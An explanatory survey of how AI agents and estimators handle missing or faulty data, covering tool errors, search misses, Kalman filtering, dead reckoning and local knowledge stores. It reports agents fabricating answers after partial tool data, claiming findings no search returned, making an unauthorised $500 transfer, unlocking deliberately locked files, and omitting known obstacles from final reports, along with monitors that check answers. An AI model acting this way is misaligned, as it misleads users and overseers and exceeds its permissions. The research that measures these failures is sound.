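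A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed only what the tool returned and kept the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit message that the data were unavailable. They also answered correctly more often after the explicit message than after partial data (60.5% compared with 42.0%), presumably because the message prompted them to look for another way to find the answer.

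The 38.3% figure probably understates how often agents accept partial data, because in nearly a third of the 324 runs meant to test this, the fault never occurred or changed nothing. However, some web responses contained rescaled numbers instead of missing rows, and an agent would have needed a second source to notice.

Explicit errors eliminated fabrication in the simpler test but not here. Model strength seems to be part of the reason. In the experiment that varied the returned data, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 33% of runs.

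The right response also depends on the error. Timeouts in this test cleared on half of all retries, so at least one of three retries would succeed 87.5% of the time. A denied permission never cleared by itself. When the researchers let agents change a locked file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in the test, but on a real system somebody may have locked the file on purpose.

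### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error appeared, the model could advise the agent after each step. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code recalculated simple sums, averages and counts and checked whether the main values appeared in any tool output. The model then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

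The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of that gain probably came from the stronger model's advice along the way. Just asking a model whether an answer was fabricated had worked badly. In an early version, 39 of the 118 rejected answers were correct and 46 were wrong.

On partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It usually didn't intervene, since no error had appeared. The final checks couldn't help much because $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received. To catch that mistake, a check needs information from outside the faulty response, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

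Similarly, telling agents never to fabricate cut fabrication after denied permissions from 15% to 6%, but not after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't follow the instruction if it hasn't noticed that anything is missing. Written reasoning helped more with noticing. When the researchers removed it, fabrication after partial data rose to 52%.

### Search tools that can report a miss

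Search engines are designed to return their best matches even when none contains the answer, so they fail without signalling it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool can report that it found nothing reliable. They took 557 questions and deleted the passages that answered them from a searchable copy of Wikipedia. When agents used the ordinary search tool, 65% of their wrong answers copied text from an irrelevant passage.

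Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly accepted the tool's refusal. On average, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. An instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence had a much smaller effect, raising the share of declined questions to 32.3%.

The wording of the refusal also mattered. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised the average to 92.5%. When the tool returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, instead of withholding them, the models declined only 29.2% of the time.

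Search-R1, a model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, almost never declined to answer. After its search tool refused four times in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. This is correct for *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both released the month before the study, usually ignored the refusal and answered from memory. They were right on about 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%.

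These results come from a tool that always correctly identified when the answer was missing, whereas real search tools have to estimate this. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a simple detector based on search scores detected 16% of the missing answers on one question set and 37% on the other. A language model used as a judge detected 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the questions that the search could answer.

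### When the required tool is missing

An agent may also find that it never had the tool a task requires. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and either decline the other or ask for clarification about it. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

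The models did best when the second version lacked a necessary tool, averaging 67%. An agent can detect a missing tool before it starts by comparing the task with its list of tools. The models averaged about 56% when a tool failed during the task and 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted.

Agents sometimes detected the problem and continued anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing, then made an unauthorised $500 transfer in the simulated environment. In the categories where the problem emerged during the task, 74% of failures to decline came after the agent had received the relevant tool result. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined, agents stopped without explaining why, which would leave a user unsure whether the task was finished.

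### Dropping a correct memory

An agent can also give a failed search too much weight. Żywot and colleagues describe cases where Qwen3-8B could answer a question from memory, but when it had access to search and found nothing, it replied that it had insufficient information. They don't report how often this happened. Giving the model direct access to tools lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%, a drop they attribute to retrieved material overriding correct knowledge.

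The results from Chandradevan and colleagues help show the downside of such caution. The table covers their 257 questions from Natural Questions, with the answers deleted from the search index. The remaining responses gave no final answer.

| Model and condition | Right from memory | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary search | 4.3% | 79.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, search tool refuses | 1.9% | 7.4% | 90.7% |
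| Opus 5.5, ordinary search | 41.6% | 52.9% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5.5, told to decline without evidence | 22.2% | 50.6% | 21.4% |

The refusal cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers by 72 percentage points and its right answers by about two. The instruction to decline cut Opus 5.5's wrong answers by only two points and its right answers by 19. The automatic scoring may have marked some right answers as wrong, but the difference between the models is large. A rule that suits a model with little relevant knowledge can make a more knowledgeable one less useful.

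A failed search is weak evidence against a well-known fact. If a ship's AI assistant searches its onboard manuals for the capital of Mongolia and finds nothing, it should still answer "Ulaanbaatar" and say that the answer comes from memory. But if a reading from the fuel gauge fails, the assistant has no memory of the current fuel level to use instead.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

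On long tasks, an agent may receive a clear error, work around it and never mention it, so the user gets a report that looks complete.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released in November 2026. According to the card, both are at about the same level as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This problem differs from silent ingestion, such as mistaking half a table for a whole one, because the agent doesn't need better evidence. It already knows about the obstacle and only needs to report it.

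OpenAI had a related problem two months earlier. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet safety standards, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and hadn't taken.

The software that runs an agent's tools can record every error the tools return and attach the list to the agent's final report, so a user can see that a file was missing even if the agent doesn't mention it.

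## Tracking a changing world without sensor readings

If the temperature sensor in the ship's engine room fails at noon, the assistant can use a model of how engine rooms heat up and cool down to estimate the temperature at one o'clock and how far off that estimate might be. Without such a model, it can only repeat the noon reading. Estimating both the temperature and the possible error requires a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything observed so far.

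### Predicting and correcting

A system with a belief state predicts how the world has changed since the last update, which usually makes the belief less certain. When a reading arrives, the system uses it to correct the prediction, which makes the belief more certain. If the system loses the sensor, it keeps predicting but can no longer correct its predictions.

The Kalman filter is the standard method when changes are linear and errors follow a bell curve. The belief then needs only two numbers: an estimate x̂ and its variance *P*, which is the average squared error. Suppose the quantity changes at each step according to

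x' = ax + noise

where the noise has variance *q*. The prediction step is

x̂' = ax̂

P' = a²P + q

The *a* is squared because *P* measures squared errors. If a reading *y* arrives from a sensor whose own error has variance *r*, the correction is

K = P' / (P' + r)

new estimate = x̂' + K(y − x̂')

new variance = (1 − K)P'

*K* is the weight the system gives to the sensor reading. If the system predicts 40 degrees with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 reads 45, *K* is 0.8. The estimate moves to 44 degrees and its variance falls to 0.8.

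Without readings, only the prediction step remains, and the result depends on *a*. The table uses a starting variance of 1 and a *q* of 0.25.

| Value of *a* | Standard deviation at the start | After 12 steps | After 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 17.5 | about 54,000 |

When *a* is 1, as for a boat drifting with nothing to pull it back, each step adds 0.25 to the variance. After 12 steps the variance is 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2. The standard deviation keeps growing, but by less with each step.

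When *a* is 0.9, the variance levels off at q/(1 − a²), or about 1.32. For example, *x* might be the difference between an engine room's current temperature and its usual temperature. If the room was 10 degrees hotter than usual at noon and each step lasts five minutes, the estimate for one o'clock is 2.8 degrees above usual. By evening the noon reading has almost no effect on the estimate, but the system's belief is still useful because it includes the usual temperature and how much the temperature varies.

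When *a* is above 1, small differences grow, as they do for a pole balanced on its end. The variance then grows without limit, and a slightly better last reading keeps the estimate useful for only a few more steps.

### How many readings are enough

Even in the unstable case, a system doesn't need every reading. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied a sensor whose readings each get through with probability λ, independently of one another. They proved that there is a critical arrival rate, above which the average variance stays bounded and below which it can grow without limit. In one dimension, with *a* above 1, the critical rate is

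λ_c = 1 − 1/a²

It is easiest to see why if the readings are perfect. Each reading then cuts the variance to zero, so the old variance survives only when a reading is lost, which happens with probability 1 − λ. This gives

average P' = (1 − λ)a² × average P + q

The average levels off only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which rearranges to the formula above. Imperfect readings make the average larger but don't change the threshold. If *a* is 1.25, the critical rate is 0.36, so a little over a third of the readings must arrive. In a simulation of such a system, the error grew sharply at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.4.

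Below the threshold, a system may still track well most of the time and only occasionally make very large errors. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold depends on how one measures error. For the average absolute error, each lost reading multiplies the error by *a* instead of *a*², so by the same reasoning the threshold falls to 1 − 1/*a*, or 0.2 in this example. The average variance grows without limit because of rare long gaps. At an arrival rate of 0.3, the chance of losing all of the next 20 readings is less than one in a thousand, but such a gap multiplies the variance by about 7,500.

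For systems with several dimensions, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only upper and lower bounds on the critical rate. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, calculated it for a much broader class of systems.

A late reading can also help if it includes the time it was taken. The method in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) stores recent observations. When a missing one arrives, the method goes back to the first gap and recalculates the belief from there.

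### Dead reckoning

A vehicle that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which uses its last known position and its own measurements of speed and direction. Small errors in these measurements grow into large errors in position over time. If the measured speed is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the estimated position is off by 60 metres after ten minutes. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the estimate is about 175 metres to the side after 10 kilometres.

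Those examples assume a constant heading error, but a gyroscope (a sensor that measures turning) often has a bias that makes the heading error grow. If the bias is *b* radians per second and the vehicle travels at speed *v*, the sideways error after time *t* is roughly

½ · v · b · t²

At 20 metres per second, a bias of 10 degrees an hour causes an error of 19 metres after 200 seconds and 1.9 kilometres after 2,000 seconds.

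In *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation*, Hanani and Kipnis (2026) explain that without an outside reference, a slowly changing gyroscope bias is hard to distinguish from a real, gradual turn. They try to reduce the problem by combining about 150 cheap gyroscopes, discarding the lowest and highest fifth of the readings at each moment and averaging the rest. This removes sudden spikes and much of the random error, but it can't remove a bias that all the gyroscopes share, for example because they warm up together. Better sensors slow the drift, but only measurements of known landmarks can eliminate it, according to *Odyssey* (2025), a collection of driving data from places such as tunnels and parking garages.

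Recent field trials show how much the drift varies. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) compared a high-end inertial system, which tracks motion using gyroscopes and accelerometers, with one that also matched the local magnetic field to a map of variations caused by underground rock.

| Trial | Distance | Final error, inertial system | Final error with magnetic map |
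|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, airspeed only | 365 km | 19.3 km | 515 m |
| Aircraft, full velocity supplied | 365 km | 319 m | 22 m |
| Van, no speed supplied | 18 km | 1.2 km | 180 m |

The difference between the two flights shows how much position accuracy depends on measuring speed. An airspeed sensor measures speed relative to the air, so unmeasured wind causes a position error. The headline result of 22 metres used velocity information that an aircraft might not have if it lost satellite signals completely, so 515 metres is the fairer figure for that case. The researchers work for Q-CTRL, which makes the magnetic system. They note that maps are missing or poor in some places, especially over the ocean.

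The map turns a magnetic reading into evidence about position. Positions where the map doesn't match the reading become less probable in the belief state, and after enough readings only a small area remains plausible. *Field validation of GNSS-independent positioning enhancement using a wearable ultra-stable quantum magnetometer* (2026) describes another trial, in which map matching reduced the error at the end of a route from 41.6 metres to 6.5 metres.

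Recognising a landmark can fix both a robot's position and its heading, but other events restore only part of the lost certainty. A robot that touches a mapped wall learns its distance from that wall, but not its position along it. Stopping doesn't reveal the robot's position, but it does expose errors in its motion sensors. The robot's true speed and turning rate are then zero, so any motion its sensors still register is error, which it can subtract when it moves again.

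NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars shows why the uncertainty in an estimate matters as well as the estimate itself. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover tracks its movement by comparing camera images taken every few feet, and on long drives its estimated position could be off by up to 35 metres. The rover might then end a drive early because some of its possible positions were on dangerous ground, even if it was safe. It had to wait for people on Earth to work out where it was, which could take a day or more. Since February 2026 it has been able to match a panorama to an onboard map made from orbit, which takes about two minutes and fixes its position to within about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the method found the right location every time.

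A system can make such decisions well only if its stated uncertainty is realistic, which during an outage depends on the *q* its engineers chose. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a tractor whose navigation software adds noise at a rate that rises steadily with the length of the outage. The designers tuned this rule by hand in a simulation and warn that it will overestimate uncertainty after short outages and underestimate it after long ones. Real drift is also hard to capture in one formula. In the flight data used by *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026), the aircraft's inertial system was already off by 92 to 2,203 metres when the test periods began.

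### Maps in the memory of agents without vision

A neural network can learn to track its surroundings without engineer-written update rules like those of a Kalman filter. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. The agents had no vision, touch or hearing, only a sensor that reported their own movement. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

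In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the target 95.1% of the time, but their routes were much less direct than those of an agent with a depth camera. On a score that combines success with the directness of the route, they got 62.9% and the sighted agent got 83.0%. The agents followed walls and could detect collisions without a touch sensor, because unusual motion after a forward move implied an obstacle. Success fell to nearly zero when the researchers limited the agents' memory to the current step, and it improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps.

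After an agent finished a route, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent at the starting point to find out what the memory contained. The second agent, which had learned to use such memories, scored 85.0% and often skipped the first agent's detours. A separate network could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. Its plans overlapped the real ones by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path.

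The motion sensor in this experiment was exact, so the agents always had their correct position relative to the start and lacked only the layout of the house. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learned agent can overcome drift. A real robot would have to build its map while its position became less certain.

Later studies developed the idea of spatial memory. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents that kept their memory between attempts at the same maze quickly found shorter routes. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) redesigned the network's memory units for spatial information, which improved long-distance navigation.

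### Agents trained with most observations missing

A map of the walls is enough in an empty house, but in a changing world an agent must also predict how things move. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) investigated whether an agent would learn to predict if it could see only some of what happened. The method, called observational dropout, gave the agent a real observation at each step with probability *p*. Otherwise, a small network generated a substitute from the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's latest action. The part of the agent that chose actions had no indication of which observations were real.

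Training rewarded the small network only for swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and balancing it there, not for making accurate predictions. The agent could still do this when it saw only 10% of the frames, and at 5% it succeeded about half the time. Each real observation reset the network to the true state, as a landmark corrects dead reckoning. The critical arrival rate gives a rough idea of why so few observations could be enough. In one dimension, a rate of 10% is enough if errors grow by less than about 5% per step.

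The network learned only what the agent needed. It learned no useful dynamics when real observations were common, but when they were rare, it learned enough for the researchers to train a new agent entirely on its predictions and transfer that agent to the real task. In one case, however, the predicted pole balanced at a slant, and the new agent could hold the real pole up only for a while.

This was an early sign that agents can learn to predict without being trained directly to do so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, later proved a general version for agents that can achieve many goals. They define a world model as something that gives the probability of each next state after an action. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability whenever an agent pushes it. We ask the agent to push the door many times and to choose in advance between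 two goals: at most *k* openings, or more than *k*. A competent agent will usually choose the likelier goal. We can work out the probability that the door opens by changing *k* and noting where the choice switches, so the agent's choices must contain that information.

If *P* is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

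Here *n* is the largest number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true value. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random.

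An agent that can handle long, varied tasks should therefore have something to predict with when its sensors fail. But the limit on the error is loose for unlikely events, since an estimate can be only a few percentage points off a 1% chance and still be several times too high. Sudden breakdowns are unlikely events, and they may be what an agent without sensors most needs to anticipate.

### Why errors compound in learned world models

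Many developers now train world models directly, as networks that predict the next observation or a compressed version of it. An agent can then practise on the model's predictions, which is cheaper and safer than practising with a real robot. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* points out that practising this way is equivalent to receiving no further observations. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so the model's mistakes accumulate.

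The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how fast this can happen. If the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and its dynamics multiply existing errors by at most *L*, then after *H* steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

*L* has the same role as *a* in the Kalman filter. With an error of 0.01 per step, the limit on the total error after 50 steps is about 0.1 if *L* is 0.9, 0.5 if *L* is 1, and 11.6 if *L* is 1.1. A model that predicts one step ahead very accurately can therefore be useless for predicting fifty steps ahead. An agent that plans using the model may make this worse by choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

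Measurements support this. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports tests in which the model MoSim was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easier to predict. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared predictions for six robot tasks. At step 50, one type of model began to make substantial errors in several tasks, and by step 100 its predictions for all three of the longer tasks were severely corrupted. Predictions made with a new training method stayed more accurate. Agents trained with this method performed better when they practised on longer predictions, within the range tested, so some error can be worth accepting if it lets the agent practise a whole task.

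Developers can also avoid feeding every prediction back into the model. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in models that predict changes in a world described in text. The false fact persisted when the model worked step by step from its own predictions, but its effect faded when the model reasoned from the starting state to a later one without reusing them.

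Another approach is to train many models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100 models, up from five in an earlier method, and changed their design so that errors could grow no faster than in proportion to the number of steps. The models' disagreement acts something like the growing variance of a Kalman filter, but it can't reveal a mistake that all 100 share. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy so far eliminates compounding errors, and that periodically returning to real observations is one useful way to limit them.

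Even an imperfect model can be much better than assuming nothing has changed. In *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026) cut off all sensor input to models of simulated walking robots and had the models predict 50 steps ahead. For the quantities that the sensors measured least often, such as the speed of the robot's body, the models' average squared error was 71–89% lower than the error from assuming the last readings still held.

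The researchers also compared models that received the age of each reading with models that didn't. They conclude that age is useful, but in their cut-off results, error fell by an average of about 80% with ages and 82% without. The models received 32 steps of history, so they may have been able to infer a reading's age from when it last changed.

### Training for missing sensors or detecting the loss

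Developers can prepare an agent for sensor failure by switching off random sensors during training, so that it learns not to depend on any single one. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), a system had to detect events using eight sensors. With four sensors missing, this training raised its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.741 to 0.982. It didn't measurably lower the score when all eight sensors worked. But with seven missing, the score rose only from 0.543 to 0.586. Training can teach a system to use overlapping information, but it can't replace information that none of the remaining sensors captures.

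Sensor failures in training also have to resemble real ones. If each reading has an independent 30% chance of disappearing, 12 missing readings in a row occur about once in two million tries, so the agent hardly ever practises a long outage. *MEMBOT* (2025) noted that few studies had tested sensor loss directly, and that most ignored outages lasting several steps. Its design keeps the belief state in a separate module from the one that chooses actions. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tests navigation systems with flickering cameras and permanent blackouts.

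Memory helps bridge gaps of either kind. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), researchers removed one agent's sound input at random for half the steps of a cooperative task. The success rate of a system with a belief state fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while that of a simpler version, which just joined its inputs together, fell to 30.9%. The researchers credit the belief state, but the two versions also combined their inputs differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much memory contributed.

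A system that detects a failed sensor can change its behavior. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) tested drones that lost camera coverage in flight. In one real flight, the drone stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees to point its working camera at the target, and continued. In the broader tests, the success rate after a loss rose from 74% for drones that started with two cameras to 92% for those with four, while the collision rate fell from 15% to 5%. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) applies the same idea to cars that share sensor data by radio. When another car's data don't arrive, the system can rely on its own sensors, reuse old data, predict the missing data or request an update, depending on the estimated risk.

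The two approaches work well together. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes a controller for the hot gas in a fusion experiment. In each training run, each of 114 sensor channels had a 30% chance of being switched off. Before a real run, an inspection identifies the faulty sensors, and the controller receives each one's average value instead of its readings. The training lets the controller work with almost any combination of sensors, and the inspection keeps faulty readings from reaching it.

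### Frozen sensors and false certainty

An inspection before the run won't catch a sensor that fails later, and the most dangerous failure may be one where the sensor keeps producing plausible readings. A frozen sensor, for example, repeats its last value as if it were new, much like a tool that returns an outdated bank balance marked "OK".

In a Kalman filter's correction equations, the reading *y* affects the new estimate but not the new variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The variance therefore shrinks whenever a reading arrives, whatever its value. Sinopoli and colleagues' version skips the correction when a reading is lost, but it needs a signal that the reading is missing.

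Suppose a boat is drifting, so *a* is 1, and it measures its position along one direction in metres, with *q* at 0.25 and *r* at 1. While the sensor works, the filter's standard deviation settles at about 0.62 metres. If the sensor stops sending readings, the standard deviation grows to about 5 metres after 100 steps, which accurately reflects the uncertainty in the boat's position. If the sensor instead keeps repeating its last reading, the real error grows to about the same size, but the filter still reports 0.62 metres because it treats each repeat as a new, independent measurement.

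Many systems reject a reading that is too far from the prediction, but this check can miss a frozen sensor. The frozen reading pulls the estimate towards itself until the prediction and the reading agree perfectly, so the check finds nothing wrong. A better check also flags readings that match the predictions too closely. In the boat example, the differences between a working sensor's readings and the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 1.3 metres. If the sensor reports to the nearest 10 centimetres, two successive readings will be identical only about 3% of the time, so ten identical readings in a row almost certainly mean a fault. This works less well for a sensor that rounds heavily, since a thermometer that reports only whole degrees may correctly give the same value for an hour.

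Checks on the computer or the robot's behaviour can also miss a frozen sensor. Perseverance runs its location software several times and compares the results, which helped engineers find damaged memory. But repeating a calculation on the same bad image would give the same wrong answer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which checks for erratic actions and uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot is making progress. A robot acting on a frozen image might not behave erratically, and the model could judge its progress only with images from a working camera.

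An agent can also test a sensor by acting. If a robot tries to turn and its camera image doesn't change, either the camera has frozen or the robot hasn't turned, and a second sensor can show which. The ship's assistant could check a fuel gauge the same way without moving anything. If the engine has run for six hours and the gauge shows exactly the same level, the assistant should trust its prediction that the fuel has gone down and ask someone to check the tank.

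## Choosing what an agent carries and what it does when the link is lost

A ship's crew can check a fuel tank by hand, but at sea they can't consult a manual they left ashore. So before the ship sails, its operator has to decide what knowledge the assistant will carry and what it should do when that knowledge isn't enough.

### Three places to keep knowledge

An assistant's knowledge can be stored in its parameters, on the same computer (as an offline encyclopedia or a set of manuals, for example), or on other computers it reaches over a network. A local store can be very broad or narrow. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) packages English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 June 2026, with 7.19 million articles split into 10.8 million searchable passages. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a phone assistant for midwives in Zanzibar that searches 63,650 passages from 87 medical guidelines.

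The midwives' store takes up about 275 MB, or roughly 4.3 kB per passage, and the model that reads it takes up 3.66 GB. At the same size per passage, the Wikipedia store would need roughly 47 GB, though passage lengths differ. A ship's computer could easily hold that much.

| | Parameters | Local store | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good on common facts, patchy on rare ones | Whatever the operator packed, rare or not | Most published material, plus live data |
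| Freshness | Ends around the knowledge cutoff | Ends at the last update | Current |
| Memory on the device | The model itself | From megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | Almost none |
| Correcting a fact | Retraining, with possible side effects | Editing one entry | The publisher corrects it |
| After disconnection | All of it remains | All of it remains, but it ages | Only saved copies remain |

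Besides being easier to correct than parameters, a local store can hold a fact that appeared only once in print, whereas a model usually learns a fact only if it appears many times in the training data. The store also has an exact date, so an assistant quoting the Wikipedia store can say that the information is from 1 June 2026. Neither the store nor the parameters contain very recent facts, such as the result of yesterday's election.

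### Models that look facts up instead of memorising them

Adding a store to an ordinary model leaves the facts in its parameters where they were. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the parameters from the start. They used another model to find the facts in Wikipedia text and insert a database lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the words "Napoleon was born on" lead to a lookup of his birth date, then the value from the database, and then the date again as ordinary text. The training loss is

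loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens that the database returns and 1 for almost all others. The model gains nothing by predicting the returned date, so it has little reason to memorise it. It learns to write the lookup and copy the result into the sentence.

Their model, which has 382 million parameters and a database of 54.6 million facts, scored 31.9% on FactScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%. Llama 2 7B, about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. The researchers also made a lookup model forget facts about fictional authors by deleting the database entries, without harming its other abilities. Retraining an ordinary model to forget the same facts made it lose related knowledge too.

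The disadvantage appears when the database is unavailable. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a successor that searches with the model's internal activity instead of a written query. They tested a 360-million-parameter version with and without its database.

| Test (scores in %) | Ordinary model | Lookup model with database | Lookup model without database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
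| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The lookup model did worse than the ordinary model on every test except FactScore when it ran without its database. With the database, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, but that benchmark measures the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, so the result compares a small model that can look up facts with a large model that relies on its parameters alone.

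A database on the same computer still works when the network is lost, so such a model could suit a ship with room for the database. The largest database that Feldman and colleagues built has 2.2 billion entries. If each compressed search key takes 96 bytes, as their compression setting implies, the keys alone need about 210 GB, while the model needs less than 1 GB. A Wikipedia-only version with 240 million entries would need about 23 GB for its keys.

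In the tests without a database, the researchers also stopped the model from attempting lookups, which forced it to answer from its parameters. An operator could instead let the model attempt the lookup and have the software report that the database is missing. Zhao and colleagues note that software can detect a failed lookup, whereas an ordinary model tends to fall back on its memory without any sign that it has done so.

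Developers can start with a knowledge base that the user already has, which on a ship might be the parts catalogue, rather than a general encyclopedia. *KARLA* (2026) trains a model to use such a knowledge base and generates the training examples from it.

### What local retrieval adds to a small model

Retrieval helps most on factual questions with short answers. *SmartRAG* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. The model answered 9.1% of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval and 66.7% with SmartRAG, while the much larger Qwen3-32B answered 40.2% from memory. A simple search method, which the researchers ran on a server, reached 62.2%, so most of the gain came from having the documents rather than from SmartRAG's search system. On TriviaQA, the small model with retrieval only matched the large one, at about 50%.

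On a OnePlus 15 phone with 16 GB of memory, the small model took a median of 36.9 seconds to begin its answer, mainly because it had to process the retrieved text first. A laptop has more room for larger models. *As We May Search* (2026) compares four small local models with the cloud model GPT-4o mini when all of them receive passages from the same local search. It describes the cloud model's advantage as real but narrow.

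Older small models often did worse with retrieval. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first sorted questions by whether each model could answer them alone. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got wrong, it gave the right answer only 14.6% of the time even when a supplied passage contained it. On questions it had got right, the same kind of passage led it to lose 41.6% of its correct answers. With ordinary search results, which often lacked the answer, it gained 8.0% of the first group and lost 51.2% of the second. It had originally known 18.5% of the answers, so the net change was

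0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 percentage points

Pandey's scoring somewhat exaggerates the problem because it required an exact match. Counting partly matching and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Some of the original correct answers were also probably lucky, and any change to the prompt would have made a few of them wrong. But telling a 3-billion-parameter model to ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

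Ren found that a newer model can also fail to benefit from retrieval. On 312 clinical cases written by Kenyan nurses, the midwives' assistant gave 27.9% of the key facts in expert answers when it used retrieval and 32.8% when it didn't. The store held something relevant for 96.5% of the cases, so missing material wasn't the main cause. Better search didn't help, but a new system prompt did. It told the model to treat the user as a clinician and to give immediate treatment steps before advising a referral. This cut evasive answers from 32.7% to 3.2% and doubled the share of key facts included from 13.9% to 27.9%, though potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

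The type of question probably explains much of the difference between these results. A trivia answer is a short phrase that the model can copy, whereas a clinical case requires it to choose and combine advice for a particular patient. Retrieval also lets a midwife open the cited guideline page and check the answer, a benefit that Ren's scores don't measure.

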